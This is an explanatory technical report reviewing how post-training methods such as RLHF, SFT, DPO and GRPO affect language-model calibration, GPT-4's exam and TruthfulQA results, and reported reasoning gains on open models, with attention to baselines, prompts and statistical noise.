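Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran the closest open counterpart to OpenAI's test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave MMLU questions to the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models. They tested each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

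| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The error rose in all six models, even though their accuracy improved by almost 5 points on average. Training accounts for an average of 0.131 of the rise, and the chat template for another 0.027. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the template accounts for about half of the rise. If OpenAI gave base GPT-4 a plain prompt and the post-trained model a chat prompt, some of the increase in error in its plots may come from the prompt format.

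The table is hard to compare with GPT-4's figures because the two may have been calculated differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they counted all four options, but their results fit a count of only the chosen answers. Gemma 3 4B, for example, has an accuracy of 58% and a reported ECE of 0.42. A model with that accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.42 on its chosen answers, but 0.21 over all four options. If OpenAI did count all four options, the comparable figure for post-trained GPT-4 would be around 0.15, similar to Qwen3 30B or Llama 3.1 8B.

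*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual queries and found larger rises in ECE. The base models' ECE ranged from 0.017 to 0.097, and the post-trained models' from 0.262 to 0.400. The paper measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. That mean also depends on how predictable the wording is, so a model that has learned a fixed style of answering may get a higher confidence score without assigning any more probability to the facts in its answer.

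### Why reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence

In pre-training, a model minimizes its loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering those probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models are well calibrated because pre-training is unlikely to miss such easy improvements. The argument requires that the correction is easy for the model to learn, so it applies best to questions where the model can predict, before it starts writing, what kind of answer it will give.

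Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. Suppose that on a certain kind of question A is right 80% of the time and B 20%, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that answers A 80% of the time and B 20% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a model that always answers A earns 0.80. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A toward 1, although A is still right only 80% of the time. After such training, the probability the model gives a letter is no longer a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

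The penalty for drifting away from the reference model limits this effect. With a penalty of size β, the best probability for an answer *y* is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and r̄ the average reward. If the reference model is calibrated at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the best probability for A is 93% when β is 0.5 and 99.9% when β is 0.1. The damage can thus be moderate or severe depending on one setting, which OpenAI did not publish for GPT-4.

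If training has mostly exaggerated the probabilities, a simple correction should undo much of the harm. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on an RLHF model that looked badly miscalibrated. They divided the logarithms of its probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 and rescaled the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. This would turn probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 into about 0.68, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11. The options stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. The same temperature largely repaired the model's calibration on three tests, which suggests that RLHF had left most of the information about uncertainty in place. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a change of temperature can't repair.

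Results for later OpenAI models partly support both the finding and the warning. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. A correction based on confidence alone can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same confidence. Still, after a correction more elaborate than a single temperature, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every benchmark in the study.

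### Which stage does the damage

OpenAI's plots compare the model from before post-training with one from after PPO, so SFT could have caused some or all of the change. Zhu and colleagues tested the stages separately on LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, and attributed the loss of calibration mainly to SFT. Calibration generally got worse as SFT went on, most with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-generated examples, and less with examples written by volunteers. Adding RLHF to the model trained on Alpaca did not significantly raise its ECE.

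This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. Their SFT experiments show that LoRA limits the damage to calibration. The preferences also came from GPT-4's rankings instead of human judgments, and the model was already miscalibrated before RLHF began.

Several of the studies that blame a later stage used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of PPO. DPO also learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, but it needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to minimise

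$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

where *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. The ratio *r* is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since DPO began, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β = 1). It goes on falling as the ratios move apart and never reaches zero. Nothing in the formula ties an answer's probability to how often such answers are right.

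Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version of it after SFT and a version after SFT and DPO. They asked each model every question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B at the same stages, also found marked overconfidence after DPO.

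Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data and averaged the ECE over seven tasks. The average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 with SFT, 0.117 with DPO and 0.135 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO. They write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, yet the ECE fell slightly with both. Only DPO made the confidence scores somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

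The choice of comparator explains much of this odd result. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so it was overconfident, and Xie and colleagues did not test the base model. Their experiment is good evidence that SFT can repair calibration, but it can't show how much of the original damage came from reinforcement learning.

The studies disagree about SFT, probably because they used different training data. Xie and colleagues tested the model on the same seven tasks they trained it on, while Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on general instructions and tested it on other material, including MMLU. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also links SFT to miscalibration and suggests a similar explanation, that the test questions come from a different distribution than the training examples. In that study,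 calibration error fell with almost no loss of accuracy when the researchers used label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for other tokens.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues fits this explanation, since it predicts good calibration only on data like the training data. But their SFT model was also trained on general instructions, and it stayed fairly well calibrated. The match between training and test data is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

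### Confidence in words

Chatbot users normally see the text of an answer, which may include a statement such as "I'm 90% sure", but not the model's token probabilities. A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated when its token probabilities are badly calibrated, as seems to have been the case with GPT-4. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the released model's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its probabilities, even after a temperature correction. OpenAI's plots therefore don't show that post-training made GPT-4 overstate its certainty to users.

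Open models did much worse when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them for a percentage. Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.17 in its base version and 0.41 when post-trained and used with its chat template. But the test was harder than the one in *Just Ask for Calibration*, which included prompts in which a model gave an answer and its confidence together. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including the three wrong ones, and asked how confident it was. Depending on how they asked, the models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, when it should have been 100%.

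Much of this excess came from attributing the answer to the assistant. When the same option appeared in the user's message instead, average confidence was 16 to 27 points lower. In GPT-5.2, a more recent OpenAI model, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The confidence a model states in words therefore also depends on the prompt, and a lab that reports it would need to publish the prompt's exact wording.

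### What follows for GPT-4

In the two studies that compared base models with their post-trained versions, calibration error rose in all eleven comparisons. This is good evidence that current post-training usually makes token probabilities overconfident, at least on factual and multiple-choice questions. The comparisons don't show that RLHF is always the cause, because they cover all of post-training at once, and the clearest stage-by-stage results concern DPO. Changing the temperature or doing further SFT corrected much of the miscalibration in the experiments that tested these fixes, so it isn't inevitable.

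The results from the open models make OpenAI's result for GPT-4 plausible but don't confirm it, because the models come from other labs, most are probably much smaller, and their post-training differed from GPT-4's. Across the six models tested on MMLU questions, the ECE rose by 0.05 to 0.36, a range too wide to predict the increase for another model.

A direct check would require both GPT-4 checkpoints, but OpenAI never released the base model to the public. Tests of the released model, such as those in *Just Ask for Calibration*, can check only the second plot, which shows the post-trained model. If their ECE differs from OpenAI's, nobody can tell whether OpenAI made a mistake or the tests used different questions, prompts or binning rules.

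OpenAI could have let readers check the calculation without releasing either model, by publishing a file with the correct letter and eight probabilities for each question, four from each checkpoint. Readers could then recompute both figures with any bins they chose and test whether a single temperature adjustment corrects the post-trained model's calibration, as it did for Anthropic's model in 2022.

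## GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 has a second before-and-after comparison, of exam scores. Appendix B lists the base model's and the RLHF model's results on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from university admission tests to sommelier certificates. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

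OpenAI documents this comparison better than the calibration plots. It identifies the model used for comparison and gives both scores for every exam, and another table in the report lists the number of questions. It also settled its prompts mostly on practice exams and then ran each final exam once, which left little room to pick a flattering run. Readers can therefore check how far the scores support the conclusion.

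### How the scores changed

After RLHF, scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Scores changed by 5 points or more on half of the exams, and the average change, ignoring direction, was 5.5 points. The overall average moved by only 0.3 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The table below has the four largest gains, the three largest losses and three other exams. The changes and standard errors are calculated from the numbers of correct answers. AP stands for Advanced Placement, a set of exams for US high-school students.

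| Exam | Questions | Base | RLHF | Change (points) | Unpaired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.3 | 8.6 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 | 12.3 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.7 | 9.0 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 | 10.8 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 | 6.5 |
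| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −3.1 | 1.8 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −5.2 | 5.8 |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% | −6.8 | 7.0 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 | 10.2 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 | 9.5 |

OpenAI's average gives every exam the same weight, so the 25 questions of the AMC 12 count as much as the 1,080 of the MKSAP. Across all 3,338 questions, the base model got 2,604 right and the RLHF model 2,597. If every question had equal weight, the average would therefore fall by 0.2 points after RLHF instead of rising by 0.3. Both changes are close to zero, but their direction depends on the weighting.

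### The chemistry olympiad, worked through

On the chemistry olympiad, the base model answered 31 of 60 questions correctly and the RLHF model answered 38, a gain of 11.7 percentage points. The unpaired standard error is 9 points, which gives a 95% interval from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 29, so even a gain this large could be noise.

The paired error could be much smaller. If seven answers improved and none got worse, it would be 4.1 points, and the gain would be hard to explain by chance. If 15 improved and eight got worse, it would be 7.9 points, and the gain would again be inconclusive. OpenAI didn't publish the answers to individual questions, so readers can't calculate the paired error.

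Another result in the report suggests how noisy the scores are. The scores in Appendix B match those from tests in which the model couldn't see the exams' images. When OpenAI gave the RLHF model the chemistry olympiad with its images, the model got 36 questions right instead of 38. Seeing the diagrams probably didn't make the model worse at chemistry. OpenAI had the model write an explanation before each answer, with some randomness in the wording, so a second run could easily differ by a few questions.

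None of the 28 changes reaches 1.96 unpaired standard errors. The closest is the loss on the MKSAP, at 1.7, and that exam has by far the most questions. If its paired standard error is close to the standard error of a single score, as Wang found on many tests, the loss would be about 2.4 standard errors. That would be significant for a single exam, but among 28 exams, one or two significant results would be expected by chance.

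By the same rule of thumb, if RLHF had no effect on any exam, scores would still move up or down by an average of about 5.7 points by chance using the unpaired errors, or about 4.1 using paired errors of the size Wang found. The actual average is 5.5 points, so the spread may be all noise, or it may include some real gains and losses of several points.

Singling out a subject after seeing the table is the kind of selection that trial registries exist to prevent. For example, scores on both chemistry exams rose, from a combined 66 to 81 correct answers out of 120, a gain of 2.0 unpaired standard errors. But nothing in the report suggests that anyone expected chemistry to improve.

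### What an equivalence test would need

A non-significant change in an exam score isn't evidence that the score stayed the same. Such a result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). An equivalence test can distinguish between the two.

Researchers first decide how large a difference would have to be to matter, for example 3 points in either direction. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those bounds, which would rule out a larger gain or loss. Drug regulators use this kind of test for generic medicines, requiring the interval for the ratio between average levels of the generic and the original in the body to fall between 0.80 and 1.25. Researchers have to fix the bounds in advance, because anyone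 who has seen the interval can choose bounds that contain it.

OpenAI's average does fairly well by this standard. The 90% interval for the change in the average, calculated with unpaired errors, runs from about −2.1 to +2.8 points. OpenAI set no bounds, but the result would have passed with bounds of 3 points and failed with bounds of 2. The claim that RLHF barely changed the average on these exams is therefore reasonable.

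For the chemistry olympiad the interval runs from −3 to +26 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls such a result undetermined: the data show neither a difference nor the absence of one. The formula he gives for planning a study shows how far the exam is from being long enough. For paired answers it comes to roughly

$$n \approx \frac{8.56\, s}{\Delta^2}$$

where *n* is the number of questions, *s* the share of questions on which the two models differ in being right or wrong, and Δ the bound. This gives an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the true effect is zero. If the models differ on one question in five and the bound is 5 points, the test needs about 685 questions. Of the 28 exams, only the MKSAP has that many.

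A lab can't add questions to an official exam, but it can have each model answer the existing ones several times. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang puts the paired standard error at 4 points, or 1 to 2 points after averaging over repeated answers. Equivalence tests are also feasible for language models. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines them with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much apparent change arises when nothing has changed.

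### Gains and losses within an exam

What the model knows could change a lot even if its average score passed an equivalence test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object to averages because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They separately count the questions that a model got right before post-training and wrong afterwards, and those it got wrong before and right afterwards.

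RLHF could have turned anywhere from 0 to 22 of the model's correct answers on the chemistry olympiad into wrong ones. At the upper end, the model would have lost 22 of its 31 correct answers and gained 29 new ones. Guessing would account for some of these changes, about 3.5 questions in each direction according to Harmon and colleagues' correction for lucky guesses with four options per question.

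Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of open models and training methods. Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Mathematics scores improved. The study suggests that gains and losses commonly offset each other and leave the average stable, but it can't show whether this happened in GPT-4. They also caution that a wrong answer after training doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the knowledge, which may just have become harder to elicit with a prompt.

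### What the comparison covers

OpenAI left out free-response questions, such as essays and worked solutions, because its way of collecting the answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions over the base model. That is a sound reason, but the result therefore applies only to multiple-choice questions. The before-and-after table also omits the bar exam, whose result OpenAI put in the abstract of its GPT-4 report.

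Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI states more broadly that RLHF doesn't significantly affect "the base GPT-4 model's capability". But for someone who wants an essay or a working program, following instructions is a large part of capability. OpenAI notes on its GPT-4 launch page that the base model needs careful prompting even to answer a question.

OpenAI adds on the launch page that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort, it actually degrades it". So OpenAI got the table's near-zero average change after working to prevent a loss. Neither document explains what that effort involved or how large the loss would have been. Another lab therefore can't conclude from Appendix B that its own RLHF will leave exam scores unchanged.

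The test settings may also have affected the comparison. For most exams, OpenAI's software took the model's answer from its explanation, but for others it prompted the model for a letter in a separate step. OpenAI noticed the mismatch afterwards and believes it made little difference. Three of the four largest gains (AP Chemistry, the chemistry olympiad and GRE Quantitative) were on exams where the RLHF model had the separate step. OpenAI doesn't specify which method it used for the base model, so part of these gains could come from how the software read the answers. But scores fell on five of the nine exams with the separate step, so it didn't help consistently.

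Outsiders could run a similar comparison on GPT-4's predecessors because OpenAI had given paying customers access to the earlier base model. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) found that the model after SFT and RLHF did about as well as its base model or slightly worse on most benchmarks, which supports OpenAI's finding. The exception was coding, where the result depended on how many attempts the models had. Post-training made the model much better at solving problems on the first attempt, largely by making it reliably solve problems that the base model could already solve at least once in 100 attempts.

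The measured effect of post-training can reverse depending on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning follows SFT, accuracy on a single attempt keeps rising while the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts falls. OpenAI's exams gave each model one attempt per question, so the scores can't show whether RLHF caused a similar drop.

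### The TruthfulQA gain

The exam table covers what post-training did not change, but OpenAI also credits post-training with making GPT-4 more truthful. Its best evidence is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. People answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best model at the time answered 58% truthfully. OpenAI reports that base GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the previous generation, and that the large improvement came after RLHF.

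The TruthfulQA comparison tests the same model before and after RLHF, which is the right design for a causal claim. But OpenAI says in a footnote that it didn't check the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions, and any overlap would have raised only the later score. OpenAI hadn't checked the data for exam questions either, and argued that such a small dataset was unlikely to contain any particular one. That argument is weaker for TruthfulQA, because people who write training examples about misconceptions may well choose the same famous ones, such as the belief that an old dog can't learn new tricks.

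A model can also improve its TruthfulQA score by learning a style of answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including their length and the number of negations. They used a revised version of the test with two options per question, which the test's creators had released after other researchers found shortcuts in the original multiple-choice format. The classifier identified the correct answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. RLHF may have taught GPT-4 to prefer cautious, negative statements, which are often the true ones on this test. That could account for some of GPT-4's gain, though nobody has measured how much.

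### Comparing across generations

OpenAI's other figure for factuality has a more basic problem, because it compares two models that differ in pre-training as well as post-training. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on nine internal tests. The launch page describes what appears to be the same gain as "40% higher", which would fit a rise from about 47% to 66%. OpenAI gives no result for base GPT-4 on these tests, so post-training could account for all 19 points or for very few of them. The same problem applies to the 82% drop in GPT-4's tendency to answer requests for disallowed content, which OpenAI also measured against GPT-3.5.

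Outsiders can confirm a gain between generations without learning what caused it. Since OpenAI's exam questions weren't available, *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) tested the two released models on the researchers' own university exam. GPT-4 scored 24 points out of 40, and GPT-3.5 scored 20.5. To work out how much each cause contributed to such a gain, the researchers would have needed details of the training or access to the base model, and OpenAI offered the public neither.

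OpenAI could have separated the causes of the 19-point gain in factuality, without disclosing how it trained the models, by running the same tests on an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4. The base model may not have been suitable, since OpenAI's expert testers had found it hard to use. But for its safety examples, OpenAI compared the launch version with an early version that could already respond to requests. Testing that early version's factuality would have shown how much of the gain came from the later rounds of training.

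## Reasoning gains from reinforcement learning, rechecked on open models

Outsiders can't retest base GPT-4, but anyone can download the base versions of Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025 many research groups applied RLVR to such models and reported large gains on mathematics tests. When other researchers checked the comparisons, several of the gains shrank or disappeared, often because the reported score before training had been too low.

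### How a weak "before" score inflates a gain

On most mathematics benchmarks, software finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with the solution. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the software can't find its answer. Suppose a base model solves 65% of the problems, but the software finds only three-quarters of its correct answers. The model scores about 49%. If reinforcement learning teaches it only to put its answers where the software can find them, its score rises by 16 points.

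Base models are especially prone to this because they continue text instead of answering questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, describes a model that wrote down a wrong option and then explained why it was wrong, as a textbook might. Software that reads only the first letter would count this as a reasoning failure.

Other test settings can have the same effect:

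| Fault in the "before" test | What happens to the untrained model | Why the fault matters less after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar answer format | It solves the problem but leaves the answer in the wrong place | Only answers in the right format earned a reward |
| Rigid parsing | The software rejects 0.5 because the solution is 1/2 | The model has learned which form the checker accepts |
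| Unsuitable temperature | Unlikely word choices derail long solutions | The model puts more probability on its favoured answers |
| Short token limit | The test cuts it off before it reaches an answer | The model has learned to finish in time |
| No worked examples in the prompt | It has to guess what kind of text should follow | The model has practised on thousands of similar questions |

Using identical settings before and after training doesn't solve the problem, since the settings may suit only the trained model.

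### Published models under a common test

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists how the developers of 21 open reasoning models tested them on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school contest. Among the settings they reported, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of answers per question from 1 to 64.

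To see how much such choices matter, they tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another contest, with 40 problems) and MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems). They ran each model 20 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices as it writes. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. The paper calls swings of 5 to 15 points standard deviations, but no standard deviation in its main results table is above 9.0, so the swings are more likely to be the differences between the best and worst runs.

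One AIME question is worth 3.3 points. R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to imitate its large model R1, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 1.5 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten. But more runs don't reduce the error from having only 30 questions. The total standard error of a single run is

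$$\sqrt{\frac{0.287 \times 0.713}{30}} \approx 8.3 \text{ points}$$

Subtracting the variance between runs leaves about 7 points of variation due to the choice of questions. Some of this cancels out when two checkpoints answer the same questions, but a gain of a few points on AIME alone is still weak evidence that a model has become better at mathematics.

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved scores by up to 15 points. On AIME 2024, one model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, and another's varied by 6. Chance probably explains part of this variation. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, the highest and lowest of the five scores would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even on identical machines.

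Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with one software package, on one type of hardware, with settings tuned for each model. The table shows some of these models' average scores before and after training, including scores on AIME 2025, which has newer questions.

| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | RL (Open-RS1) | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
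| R1-Distill-1.5B | RL (FastCuRL) | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | RL (DeepScaleR) | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL (Oat-Zero) | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL (Open Reasoner Zero) | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

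The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Among the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues credit only DeepScaleR with robust gains. They judge that FastCuRL's improvement did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. That may be too harsh, since its gain of 4.7 points is about 2.3 standard errors, counting only the variation between runs.

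The gains from reinforcement learning on base models held up better. Every 7-billion-parameter model trained from a Qwen base gained more than 10 points on MATH-500. Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which suggests overfitting to older problems, while Open Reasoner Zero improved on both.

SFT brought the most consistent gains, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that it is the more mature method. Their comparison can't show that SFT is better in itself, because the SFT models learned from solutions written by larger models, while the RL models had to find their own. The paper also treats Qwen's official "Instruct" models as the standard that most RL methods fail to reach, but those models were themselves trained with RL.

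### The dispute over "Spurious Rewards"

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an online analysis of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Prabhu had also worked on the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the seven papers reported "before" scores well below those that Qwen's developers or Hochlehnert and colleagues had published for the same models. In quite a few cases, even the "after" score was lower than the independently published "before" score.

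*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it initially scored 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model. From that baseline, the model's 70.8% with random rewards would be a gain of only 6.5 points.

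A reader objected in the comments that this subtraction mixes two test set-ups. A better set-up might have added 15 points to the "after" score too, leaving the gain as it was. To check, someone would have to run the same set-up on the model before and after training. The critics agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the trained checkpoints had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, which does not mean the claims are false.

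*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the analysis by Chandak and colleagues as an attempted replication that "failed to see improvements", but they compared published scores and did not rerun the models. Rerunning them may since have become possible, because a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, links to code and models.

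### What the prompt alone can do

The appendix of *Spurious Rewards* contains better evidence on the dispute than the published scores do. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts:

| Prompt | Score | Answers the software could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt of Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
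| The prompt of SimpleRL-Zoo, another RL project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Putting meaningless Latin text in the prompt added 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as training with random rewards. Unreadable answers explain only some of the differences in score between prompts. With the default prompt, the model got about 63% of its readable answers right, so perfect formatting might have added 13 points. But the "Math Problem:" prompt scored higher than the default even though it produced fewer readable answers.

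Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each prompt. With the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts, the models finished with similar scores, although they had started up to 14 points apart. A better prompt therefore raised the "before" score much more than the "after" score, which partly answers the reader's objection. The 21.4-point gain is real under one prompt, but its size depends heavily on that prompt.

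### How random rewards can raise a score

Shao and colleagues argue that training on random rewards strengthens habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 61% of the answers with code right, compared with 28% of those without. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. Just making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points.

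They trace the effect to GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here *r_i* is the answer's reward, and *r̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With random rewards, the average of *A_i* is zero for every kind of answer, so training should not favour any of them. But GRPO also clips updates to stop a token's probability from changing too much at once. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to about 0.12, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping therefore favours what the model already does often. When the researchers removed it, random rewards no longer helped on average, though a few runs improved by chance.

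Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo 2 models, which lack the useful coding habit. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without "genuine capability improvements". By then, their interpretation was close to that of their critics.

In its ICML 2026 summary, *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a control for other RL studies. Such a run works like a placebo in a drug trial. The model goes through the same training steps and learns the same test format, but the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. In the paper's own experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, a much better estimate of what the correct answers contributed than the full 29.1-point gain.

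### Whether the model already knew the answers

Contamination is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of Qwen's gains from spurious rewards to test questions in its pre-training data. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found signs of contamination. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

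But Wu and colleagues don't think leaks are the main cause. On a set of puzzles about newly invented mathematical operations, neither model could complete the questions from memory, yet random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On most of the other logic puzzles, random rewards had little effect or made the models worse. Wu and colleagues argue that methods like random rewards work when the model is already good at the task, which they measure by how often it solves a problem at least once in several attempts. Correct rewards also worked on tasks where the model started out weak, raising Qwen's score on one set of logic puzzles from 1.5% to 42.6%.

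The study appeared at ICLR in 2026, and its abstract keeps the same conclusion (Wu and colleagues call the property "model-task alignment"). That conclusion may be right, but a weak baseline would produce a similar pattern. A model that often puts its answers in the wrong format will fail on many single attempts and still succeed at least once in several. The "before" score is again low. Wu and colleagues report 40.8% on MATH-500 for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Rewarding the right format, whether or not the answer was correct, added 14.5 points, compared with 30.2 for rewarding correct answers. Retesting the untrained models with several prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

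### Bugs in the method being compared

A paper that presents a new training method usually compares it with an existing one. If the researchers run the existing method badly, the new one looks better, even when the test settings are perfect. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found this problem in several papers that proposed mixing SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage. Those papers had reported better results than the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

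Two software bugs affected the SFT side of these comparisons. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into small portions and adds up the corrections from all of them before it changes the model. Since September 2024, one option in DeepSpeed, a widely used software library, had passed on only the corrections from the first portion, so the model learned from a fraction of its data without any error message appearing.

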